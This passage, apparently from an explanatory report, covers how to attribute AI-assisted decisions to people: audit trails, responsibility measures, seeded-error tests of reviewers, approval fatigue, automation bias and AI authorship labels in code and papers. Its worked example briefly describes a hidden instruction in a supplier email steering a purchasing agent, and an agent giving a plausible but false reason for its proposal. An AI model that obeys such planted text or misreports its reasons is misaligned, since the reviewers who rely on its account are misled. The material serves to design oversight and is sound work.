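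*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a design for checking and recording individual actions. The system's designers write down each rule that an agent must obey, where the rule came from, when the software should check it and what should happen if the agent breaks it. The software then checks rules before, during and after an action, and passes some cases to a person. An auditor should be able to determine from the record which rules applied to each action, where the software checked them, what the result was and what happened next. For order 4471, that would include whether the software had checked Alice's spending limit.

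Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random starting points. When the software could evaluate the rules exactly, the agent broke none of the strict ones. It also went over its softer limits 89.5% less than a comparison system that had the same kind of machine-readable rules but not SARC's way of responding to breaches. Besanson presents this as a test of the mechanism under controlled conditions, not an estimate of its performance in a real company. The results show that the software enforced its rules, but they don't show whether an investigator could reconstruct a disputed order. If the designers had written the wrong spending limit, the record would show that the agent complied with it.

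Neither design focuses on where the agent got its information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping two maps of an agent's work. A delegation graph shows who gave authority to whom, and a provenance graph shows where content came from and where it could go. For order 4471 the two might look like this:

```
delegation    Alice -> purchasing-agent-7 -> purchasing system
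provenance    supplier's email -> agent's summary -> proposed order
```

If the supplier's email contained a hidden instruction to order 40 chairs instead of 4, the delegation graph would look normal. An investigator would need the provenance graph to trace the order back to the email.

A company could use the three approaches together, with Ojewale's trail recording who put the agent into service, SARC recording which rules each order passed, and a provenance graph recording what the agent had read. But the most useful fields for judging whether Alice made the decision are still those about her screen, her edits and her timing.

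### What a model's explanation proves

Agents often give reasons for what they propose. The record might contain a note from purchasing-agent-7: "Recommended because the price matches the last three orders." The note is worth keeping, since Alice may have relied on it. It is evidence of what the model wrote, but it doesn't prove why the model acted.

An investigator can check parts of the note. The company's files will show whether the last three orders had the same price, and the provenance graph may show whether the agent opened those orders. The note is misleading if the agent never opened them. Even if every detail is true, the note may not give the real reason for the proposal, because the agent may have proposed the order because of the hidden instruction in the email and produced a plausible reason afterwards.

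Ojewale and colleagues accept a similar limit for audit trails in general. A trail can establish that one event followed another, but not that the first caused the second.

### How much to keep

A more detailed approval record exposes more private information. A picture of Alice's screen might include a colleague's salary or a customer's address. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content to a minimum and preferring metadata to raw text. This conflicts with the case for storing exactly what the reviewer saw.

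One compromise is to put only a digest of the screen in the chain and keep the picture in a separate store with tighter access. The company can later delete the picture without breaking the chain, but it can then no longer show what Alice saw unless someone else kept a copy to compare with the digest. The company also has to add random data before computing each digest. Otherwise, anyone who obtained the digest of a short text such as "approved, EUR 3,200" could try likely amounts until one matched. AP2 requires this precaution and also lets the agent show a merchant only the buyer's limits that apply to the purchase.

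Storage is probably the least of the difficulties. If a picture takes 200 kilobytes and Alice approves 400 orders a month, her pictures take up 80 megabytes a month. A thousand employees like her would produce just under a terabyte a year, which is cheap to store. Searching the records is harder because, as Ojewale and colleagues note, a busy system can generate millions of them. Most will describe routine steps by agents, for which a line of text is usually enough.

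Surveillance of staff is a more serious objection. A record that shows Alice answering in four seconds, without opening the quote, could help settle a dispute, but her manager could also use such records to rank the whole department by speed. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers, and they want access to the logs to be auditable too. Surveillance could also make the timings useless as evidence, because employees who know that managers watch them can leave each prompt open for a minute before clicking "yes". A company could reduce this risk by opening the detailed records only for disputes and planned audits, and by logging who opens them.

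## Testing whether a reviewer decides or passes on the model's answer

An approval record might show that Alice approved an order in four seconds without opening the quote. It doesn't show what she would have done if the order had been wrong, which is how judging an order differs from relaying the agent's proposal. An investigator can look for evidence of this in the pattern of her past decisions, or in how she responds to deliberately planted wrong recommendations.

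### A measure of the reviewer's contribution

Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing each purchase order, and Alice makes the final decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much of the outcome came from her. They call this causal responsibility, and in its simplest form it is a ratio:

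```
H(Z|Y) / H(Z)
```

Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is the outcome. H is entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. It is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a result that never varies. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows the recommendation.

Over 1,000 orders, the model recommends approval 500 times and refusal 500 times. Alice departs from it in 15 cases of each kind:

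| | Alice approved | Alice refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommended approval | 485 | 15 |
| Model recommended refusal | 15 | 485 |

The calculation takes three steps:

1. Alice approved 500 orders and refused 500, so the outcome of any one order is as uncertain as a coin toss. H(Z) is 1 bit.
2. For someone who knows the recommendation, the outcome matches it 97% of the time. The remaining uncertainty, H(Z|Y), is −0.97 × log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 × log₂ 0.03, or about 0.19 bits.
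3. Dividing 0.19 by 1 gives a responsibility of about 0.19.

If Alice had never departed from the model, the recommendation would have settled every outcome and her score would have been 0.

The score isn't the share of decisions that Alice made. She changed 3% of the outcomes and scored 0.19; if she had changed 10%, she would have scored 0.47. A high score also doesn't mean good judgement, since she could have scored the maximum of 1 by ignoring the model and tossing a coin. If she had done the opposite of every recommendation, she would have scored 0, because the recommendation would still have determined every outcome.

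This version also works only if the model sometimes recommends each answer. Alice's purchasing agent sends her only the orders it recommends approving. If she refused 10 out of 400, she would score 1, because an investigator couldn't use the agent's identical recommendations to work out which orders she refused. Douer and Meyer's full formula also uses everything the machine measured and calculated, but an organisation may not have kept all of that data.

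The measure assumes that the reviewer's behaviour is stable. Alice might challenge 30 of the first 200 orders and none of the next 800, and her average would hide the change. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation for different periods.

Douer and Meyer also found that the score can be the same whether a person must approve each action or can only veto it, because the person gets the same information either way. Baum and Laux call these roles a gate and a switch, and consider them different in kind. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time, including whether Alice is awake to object.

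None of this works for order 4471 alone, since a single decision has no pattern to measure. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two measures for single decisions. The first compares what the person would have believed from the machine's information alone with what they would have believed from their own. If the machine's information alone would have led to the same belief as everything together, the person contributed nothing. The second scores how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew, with 1 for the best available choice. Both require an estimate of what Alice knew, and the second also requires an estimate of what she stood to gain or lose from each outcome. The first also assumes that she weighed the evidence rationally, so it describes an ideal reviewer in her position more than Alice herself.

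### An expert and a careless clicker with the same score

Suppose two people review those 1,000 orders. Bea studies every order, agrees with the model in 970 cases and overrules it in 30. Carl means to accept every recommendation but clicks the wrong button 30 times. If both depart from the model 15 times in each direction, they get the same score, 0.19.

If the correct answers eventually become known, they can distinguish Bea from Carl. Suppose the model was wrong about 30 orders. Bea may have overruled it on most of them. Carl's slips fell at random, so only about one of them would have landed on an order the model got wrong. But many decisions never get a clear answer. A refused order, for example, leaves no delivery to inspect.

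A company can also ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the model's. Bea's first answer might match the model's in 940 cases. After seeing its advice, she might change her mind in 30 of the other 60 and keep her answer in the rest, which gives the same 970 agreements. The record would show that she reached 940 of them independently. Carl would have to guess, and since half the recommendations are approvals, his guesses would match the model's about half the time.

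This procedure changes behaviour as well as measuring it. According to the summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on AI when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. So Carl might start reading the orders, which would be good for the company but would make the results a poor guide to how he works when the model's answer appears first. The procedure also takes time, so a company might use it for only one order in twenty.

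Comparing review times across many orders is more useful than looking at the time spent on one, which reveals little. Bea should take longer to review an unusual contract than a routine order for paper, while Carl's times would probably depend little on how difficult the order is.

Written reasons can help too, provided that reviewers also give them when they agree with the model. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's toolkit, tells organisations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why. A log of overrides alone would contain 30 of Bea's decisions and none of the 970 in which she agreed. The toolkit also calls for the considerations behind a reviewer's final decision, which would cover those too. A reason is most convincing if it mentions something that wasn't in the model's explanation, such as "I phoned the warehouse and they are down to two boxes",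 because the reviewer couldn't easily have copied it.

### Seeded errors

The most direct test is to give the reviewer wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewer accepts. Suppose that over several months the company hides 40 bad orders among the real ones, each with a recommendation to approve.

| | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | 36 of 40 | 90% | about 77% to 96% |
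| Carl | 2 of 40 | 5% | about 1% to 17% |

The interval is the range of underlying catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. Bea could have been a little lucky, but even the bottom of her range is far above the top of Carl's. Forty errors are too few for finer comparisons. A colleague who caught 32 of them would have an interval of about 65% to 90%, which overlaps with Bea's. With only 10 seeded errors, catching 9 would give a range of roughly 60% to 98%.

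A high catch rate means little without a count of false alarms, since someone who refused every order would catch all 40. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, acknowledges that planted errors don't measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) deals with this by also giving the AI reviewers a clean copy of each paper. A company could similarly count how many sound orders Bea refuses.

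The choice of errors also matters. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* grades its errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and spreads them over several copies of each paper so that no copy contains an unrealistic number. For purchase orders, a blatant error might be 4,000 chairs for an office of 40 people, and a subtle one might be a repeat of last month's order under a slightly different supplier name. Omissions can be errors too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* had to delete text from papers, as well as insert mistakes, to get good test errors. A purchasing test might remove the page of a quote that gives the delivery charge.

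The reviewer must have a fair chance of spotting each planted error. If the screen hides the item list and Bea misses a wrong item, her miss may reflect the screen's design more than how carefully she reviews. Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes the agent makes, so a catch rate is better for comparing reviewers, or the same reviewer over time, than for predicting how many real errors will get through.

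AI companies could use such tests on their own staff. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose what share of deliberately planted flaws, such as a code change that secretly gives an attacker a way in, gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They also want companies to report the time from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a fix.

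The combined share is the right number for safety, but it may not show what the reviewers contributed. Suppose monitors catch 38 of 40 seeded flaws and the human reviewers miss the other two. The company could report that it caught 95%, although its reviewers caught nothing. To show how the reviewers performed, it would have to publish a separate figure for flaws that reached them without a warning from a monitor.

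#### Planting errors in live work

If Carl approves a seeded error, such as an order for 4,000 chairs, something has to stop the order before it reaches the supplier. The system could keep a protected list of seeded orders and block them after approval. Someone independent of the purchasing team should control that list, because anyone who can add to it can also cancel real orders or pass off a real mistake as a test.

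If an order planted to test reviewers stays in the audit trail without a label, an investigator may later mistake it for fraud. But the label must stay hidden from reviewers, or they will look for it.

Tests that use false recommendations are harder to justify when the decisions are about people. A false recommendation to refuse a real applicant who qualifies for a loan could delay the money, even if the lender corrects the result the same day. Invented applicants or old cases with known answers avoid that harm, although reviewers may recognise them. A hospital would have even more reason to avoid using false recommendations for current patients.

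Seeding also involves deceiving staff. The ICO lists "mystery shopping exercises" as an option, where organisations supply deliberately misleading information, apparently to see whether reviewers will disagree with the AI. A fair organisation would tell reviewers in advance that tests take place, without saying when, and explain each one afterwards. Managers shouldn't punish someone for a single miss, because one miss proves very little and frightened reviewers may start refusing everything.

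Even a fair test can change how reviewers work. Reviewers who expect planted errors may be more careful, which is useful while the tests continue, but if the tests stop, the results will overstate how careful they are. Frequent planted errors could also make reviewers think the model is worse than it is and reject good advice. And someone who finds a real attack might assume it is another test and not report it.

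### What people approve when an agent asks

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran something close to a seeded test of permission prompts. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which the day's task required 11. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the task, such as reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

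Yan compared three arrangements. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

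Of 121 people who completed the study, 113 remained after exclusions. They were US residents from outside the software industry.

| Arrangement | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved at a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Model screens actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Person sets standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

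People who had written their own rules had the worst protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant made a request, and they usually approved it. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

After adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided everything. The 14.5-point gap with the model-screened group was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

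It isn't clear why people with standing rules approved more. Those who chose "never" for a category didn't see prompts for it, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because even when the people who didn't see the prompt are counted, 15 of the 35 with standing rules (43%) approved the public post about travelling, compared with 21% of those who decided every action.

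Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, since someone who agreed to $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it. But some participants with standing rules approved actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases where they were later prompted about such an action.

The simulation had no real consequences. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the results were similar without them. Participants in all three arrangements reported feeling highly in control, so Alice's own sense of control would be poor evidence that she was in control.

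#### Approval fatigue

Yan's participants faced at most 18 prompts, probably too few to cause approval fatigue, the tendency to give each request less attention as requests pile up. Developers who use coding agents can face hundreds in a session.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were probably less careful than they reported, since people tend to overstate their own diligence. One interviewee said that checking defeated the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

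About three-quarters of the practitioners said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Someone who approves dozens of requests to read files without checking them may still examine a request to delete one. Seeded tests should therefore include several kinds of request, because the catch rate for harmless-looking requests may not predict the rate for others.

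Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because careful users would approve about as many if 93% of the requests were reasonable. An investigator would need to know how often users approve the unreasonable ones, which Yan measured.

Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, human review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports of agents misusing files, mostly because users had turned off the prompts. The model was a factor in 168 reports and the software around it in 218, so the reviewer was rarely the only weak point. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent loss. We can't tell from these reports how often agents cause damage, because people seldom write in public about an agent that worked.

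People paid little attention to prompts even before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few people attend to or understand the permission screens they see when installing an app, and that people accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar ones. Agents make prompts harder to judge because the information a reviewer needs may be elsewhere in the task. For example, sending a file to a colleague looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent has just pasted salaries into it.

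Fewer prompts with more information might help. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in products show only a raw command on one line. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to constant approval in commercial agents is often a model that reviews the requests, and users may have little or no control over it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen them together. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it needed fewer interactions with the user and succeeded as often as before. A tired user could still accept the whole batch unread, but asking someone to review the actual changes once is more reasonable than asking them to guess repeatedly what commands will do.

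### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to follow bad advice or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The size of the bias varies widely in recent experiments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

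In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an advisor and answer those again. In most versions the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed a model with a good record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%.

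Feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure. In the first experiment, the last discussion was about a question the participant had little confidence in answering. When the model had been wrong four times in a row, with feedback each time, 61% of participants still switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Most reviewers don't get this kind of feedback. Alice may never hear that an order she approved was poor value. If the company tells her about each seeded error soon after she reviews it, the test could give her that feedback and also train her.

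Wrong advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the model nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

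In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to the model raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying 10 cents for a correct answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one made people consult the model less and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

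The effect persisted when the advice appeared automatically, which is how most approval screens present it. Without payments, 35% of responses were refusals when there was no AI advice, compared with 1% when the advice was on the screen. A company that gives Alice a "not sure, ask a colleague" button shouldn't assume she will use it when the agent's recommendation is beside it.

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, the researchers secretly varied whether an AI assistant answered reasoning puzzles correctly. Compared with participants who had no assistant, those who had one were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*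 reports that a cash bonus combined with immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, which still left most of it unchallenged.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found much less deference. Members of the public followed incorrect advice from a decision-support system in 9.0% of cases, and US military cadets at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. With reviewers like these, an employer should worry at least as much about the rejection of good advice as about deference.

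These percentages aren't directly comparable, because one experiment used a persuasive conversation, another used obscure film trivia and a third used a decision-support system. They do show that Alice's employer couldn't use a general rate of automation bias to work out how she behaves. The employer would have to test her on purchase orders, with the screen she normally uses.

### When agreeing with the model is the right decision

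A reviewer who almost always agrees with the model may be acting sensibly. Suppose the model is right about 99% of orders and Alice, working alone, is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 orders, they would disagree about 108 times, with the model right in 99 cases and Alice in 9. She would make 100 mistakes if she always followed her own judgement, but only 10 if she always accepted the model's answer.

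Douer and Meyer prove a more general version of this. As a machine gets better at telling good cases from bad, a rational person relies on it more, and their own causal responsibility falls. In their numerical example, the person's share of responsibility drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person, and approaches zero when it is three times as good. They conclude that demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile" if the human has nothing to add.

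So neither near-total agreement nor a low responsibility score proves negligence. But even when Alice's deference is rational, she has judged the model's reliability rather than each order. If she follows the model without looking at the orders, she will miss every seeded error, just as Carl would, and an investigator would need other evidence to tell her policy from his carelessness. That evidence could include her comparison of a few hundred of the model's past recommendations with the results, and a written explanation of why she trusted it.

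A company that wants a reviewer to defer to the model should say so in its records. "Approved by the model under a policy set by alice" is more accurate than "alice approved". That wording may be legally inconvenient for a lender in Britain, because the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires a person's part in a decision to be active and not a token gesture. But the less accurate record leaves employees to take the blame for decisions they barely influenced. Douer and Meyer warn that this can expose people to unjustified legal liability and lead them to blame themselves.

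Alice can still be useful in the nine cases where she is right and the model is wrong if she can tell them from the other 99, which the calculation above assumed she couldn't. She is most likely to recognise them when she knows something the model doesn't. For example, if she has heard that the office will close in March, she should refuse new furniture for it, however good the price. On a better approval screen, she might therefore enter what she knows that isn't in the file instead of repeating the model's analysis.

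She may also care about different things. Douer and Meyer found that people should rely less on a machine, even a much better one, if it weighs the possible mistakes very differently than they do. In one example, the machine was three times as good as the person at telling the cases apart, but the person's responsibility was still 40% to 50% when their thresholds for acting were very different. It was less than 10% when the thresholds were similar. A model might pick an option that saves €200 but has a small risk of late delivery, while Alice knows that the chairs are for a conference on Monday.

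People do some of their most valuable work before or after individual decisions. They can set spending limits, choose which cases need a closer look, test the model on past orders and stop it when its error rate rises. A count of approvals would include none of this work.

For decisions about people, a reviewer's accuracy isn't the only consideration. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that work on human oversight usually focuses on the professional using the system, and should also cover whether the person affected has room to understand and question the decision. An applicant whose loan a model refused gains little from a reviewer who looks at the same file and agrees for good reason. The applicant needs someone who will listen to facts missing from the file, such as a new job that starts next week, and who has the power to change the answer.

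## Attributing code and papers that models wrote and people submitted

People assume that the name on a program or research paper belongs to whoever did the work, whereas when Alice approves an order, everyone involved knows that software may have prepared it. A programmer can now ask a model for a fix and submit it as their own, and a researcher can do the same with a proof. The name still correctly identifies who submitted the work and will have to answer for it, but it's weak evidence of who produced it.

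### Author, committer, reviewer and signer

Most software projects use Git, a version control system that stores each change as a "commit" with names and a message attached. In this invented example, Nina asked a model for a check that blocks duplicate orders. She emailed the result to Omar, who looks after that part of the purchasing system:

```
commit 8c2f1e7
Author:  Nina <nina@example.com>
Commit:  Omar <omar@example.com>

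    Reject duplicate purchase orders

    Assisted-by: LLM
    Signed-off-by: Nina <nina@example.com>
    Reviewed-by: Ruth <ruth@example.com>
    Signed-off-by: Omar <omar@example.com>

+ if order.id in seen:
+     raise DuplicateOrder(order.id)
```

Git records an author, who is supposed to be the person who wrote the change, and a committer, who is the person who added it to the project. It doesn't verify either name.

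The lines below the title follow conventions that vary between projects, and anyone who can edit the message can type them. "Reviewed-by" means that Ruth examined the change and found it acceptable. "Signed-off-by" is closer to a legal statement. In the Linux kernel, signers use it to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, as set out in the Developer Certificate of Origin. The signer doesn't have to be the author. Omar signs too, because he passed on Nina's change.

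A "co-authored-by" line credits an additional author, and some coding agents add one for themselves. An "assisted-by" line discloses that a tool helped without crediting it as an author. Neither line shows how much the model did, so Nina's commit would carry the same label whether the model had written both lines of code or had only suggested the name "seen".

### The Linux kernel's rules

The Linux kernel's policy document, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents from adding a sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, check the licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

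The Linux kernel's policy on AI code came out of a 2025 meeting of its maintainers, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). They agreed that a human had to be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. Purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for an agreement, promised to write it down but not to enforce it. The text shipped with Linux 7.0.

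Enforcement would be difficult anyway. If Nina deleted the "assisted-by" line, the code would look the same. She might be tempted to, since reviewers may read a labelled patch more critically.

The label originally had to name the tool and the model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" in the patch *coding-assistants*. He argued that the longer form gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and little useful information, and that the short form still alerts reviewers who want to take special care. Three people reviewed the patch, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, signed it. A rival patch, *Documentation*, would have removed the labelling rule.

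The short label is probably enough for a reviewer deciding how closely to read, but it's less useful a year later. If one model turned out to repeat the same security mistake, maintainers couldn't use the labels to find its patches.

### How a label disappears

A month after Nina's fix, Omar needs a similar check for invoices. He copies her two lines into another file, changes the names and commits the result:

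```
commit 41da90b
Author:  Omar <omar@example.com>
Commit:  Omar <omar@example.com>

    Tidy up invoice checks

+ if invoice.id in known:
+     raise DuplicateInvoice(invoice.id)
```

The command `git blame` finds the commit that last changed a line. For the invoice check, that is Omar's commit, which has no label. Omar hasn't lied to anyone and may have forgotten that a model was involved. Even without copying, `git blame` can show that somebody modified a line but not whether a human, an AI or both did it, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out.

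Developers often "squash" several commits into one and write a new message for it, which also removes the label if they leave out the "assisted-by" line. People also leave labels on code the model didn't write, as Nina would if she rewrote the model's code from scratch before committing it and kept the label.

Some newer tools record authorship line by line. Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, has proposed *Agent Trace*, an open format that records which model contributed which lines of a file and links them to the conversation with the agent. Cunniffe's *Shipping Message-level Attribution* describes Git AI, which links each line to the specific part of the conversation that produced it, including the user's message, the model's reasoning and the resulting edit. These records could show that Nina asked for "a duplicate check", or that she rejected two versions before accepting a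 third. The rejections would be decent evidence that she was using her own judgement.

Git AI files its records under the commit's hash. Rewriting a commit changes the hash, so a person or tool then has to move the record to preserve it. *agentdiff*, a tool that uses the Agent Trace format, gives each record its own identifier so that it survives squashing and similar operations. Neither approach would have caught Omar's invoice check if he typed it by hand in an editor with no AI tool running.

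### What "share of code written by AI" counts

AI companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes. The figures are hard to compare, because they can count quite different things. Suppose a team adds ten changes to its software in a week:

| How the team made them | Changes | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wrote tests on a nightly schedule, with nobody steering it | 1 | 820 |
| A developer directed a model, which wrote the code | 6 | 120 |
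| A developer wrote the code by hand | 3 | 60 |

AI wrote 94% of the lines, contributed to 70% of the changes, and made 10% of the changes without human steering. The team could truthfully publish any of these numbers, and a person may have reviewed every change before the team accepted it.

Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 show a similar gap. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI research and development are being automated while humans remain involved, and that there has been no significant end-to-end acceleration.

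The 88% figure is more useful than the share of code for working out who decided, but it combines very different kinds of involvement. A developer who redesigns a change halfway through has steered it, but arguably so has one who types "use the existing function" and gives no further input.

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, Google says that AI generates 75% of new code across the company, up from 25% in October 2024, and that engineers then review the generated code. Meta has set targets for code changes instead. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta wanted 55% of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted" by the end of 2025. A change could presumably count as agent-assisted even if an agent had written only a small part of it.

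The method of counting matters as well as the unit. A Cursor dashboard calculates AI's share of committed lines by comparing line "signatures", according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*. If a developer edits a model's line before committing it, the signature may no longer match, and the dashboard could count the line as human-written.

#### Anthropic's two measures

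According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released its coding agent in February 2025.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, asks how much of its AI research and development AI performs. Claude "leads" 26% of that work, as Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

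1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved.
4. A separate Claude evaluator rated the automation on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human intervention.

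More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none of it reached AL5. The share that Claude led had been below 1% in February.

The 80% and 26% figures are compatible, since someone may spend a week deciding which experiment to run and then have Claude write all the code for it in an hour. The second measure gives some weight to that week, which a count of lines leaves out. But it relies on one version of Claude to judge from written records how much other copies of Claude did, and a decision that two researchers reached over lunch may not appear in Slack. The result also depends on how finely the tasks are divided, since splitting one automated job into ten would raise the AI's share.

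These percentages can't establish who wrote a particular commit. Claude would be the best guess for the author of an unlabelled line that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but an investigator couldn't be sure.

### STOC 2027 and the author's video

Academic conferences have the same problem with papers. In August 2026, the computer scientist Feige wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI and as good as papers at major theory conferences was becoming more common. A paper's quality is therefore no longer much of a clue to whether a person or an AI wrote it.

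STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded with rules that it describes as experiments. The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Under the *Call for Papers*, authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use, though not minor copy-editing. Every listed author must be human and is responsible for the paper. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names.

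Authors must also submit a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to present it and be visible. AI may help with the slides and editing but can't give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, and they still judge mainly the paper, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

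This tests whether an author understands the result, whoever or whatever found it. Suppose a model produces a proof and Farah spends a month working through it until she can explain every step. She should pass. Goran, who proved his theorem himself but explains it badly, could fail. Both outcomes are wrong if the purpose is to find out who had the idea, but they make more sense for a conference, where people come to hear talks and ask questions. Goran could still fail unfairly if reviewers mistake nerves or weak English for a lack of understanding. The instructions partly guard against this by telling reviewers to ignore production quality.

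A well-prepared presenter could hide a good deal. Farah could leave out that a model found the proof, and a fluent talk wouldn't reveal it. Only one author has to appear, so her four co-authors might never have read the paper. A presenter who understands much less than Farah could read out a script that a model wrote, re-record any stumbles and pass quickly over the step they can't follow. The organisers say they worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions, but nobody can ask questions during a recorded talk.

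The videos also take time to make and watch. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. At 25 minutes each, watching every video once would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. That's probably why watching is optional. Huiberts (2026), in *The STOC Video*, describes spending half a week on a polished video for the 2026 conference, but a plain Zoom recording satisfies the new rule.

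### Choosing between disclosure, process records and explanation

Disclosure takes almost no effort. A commit needs one line, and STOC suggests a paragraph on "AI methodology" in every paper, even if the authors used no AI. People rarely claim falsely that a model helped them, so a label is fairly good evidence that one did, but a missing label is weak evidence that none did unless the authors had no reason to hide it. STOC's approach helps because authors who may use AI freely have less reason to hide it. If authors sign a statement that they used no AI and it turns out to be false, the organisers can also act on that.

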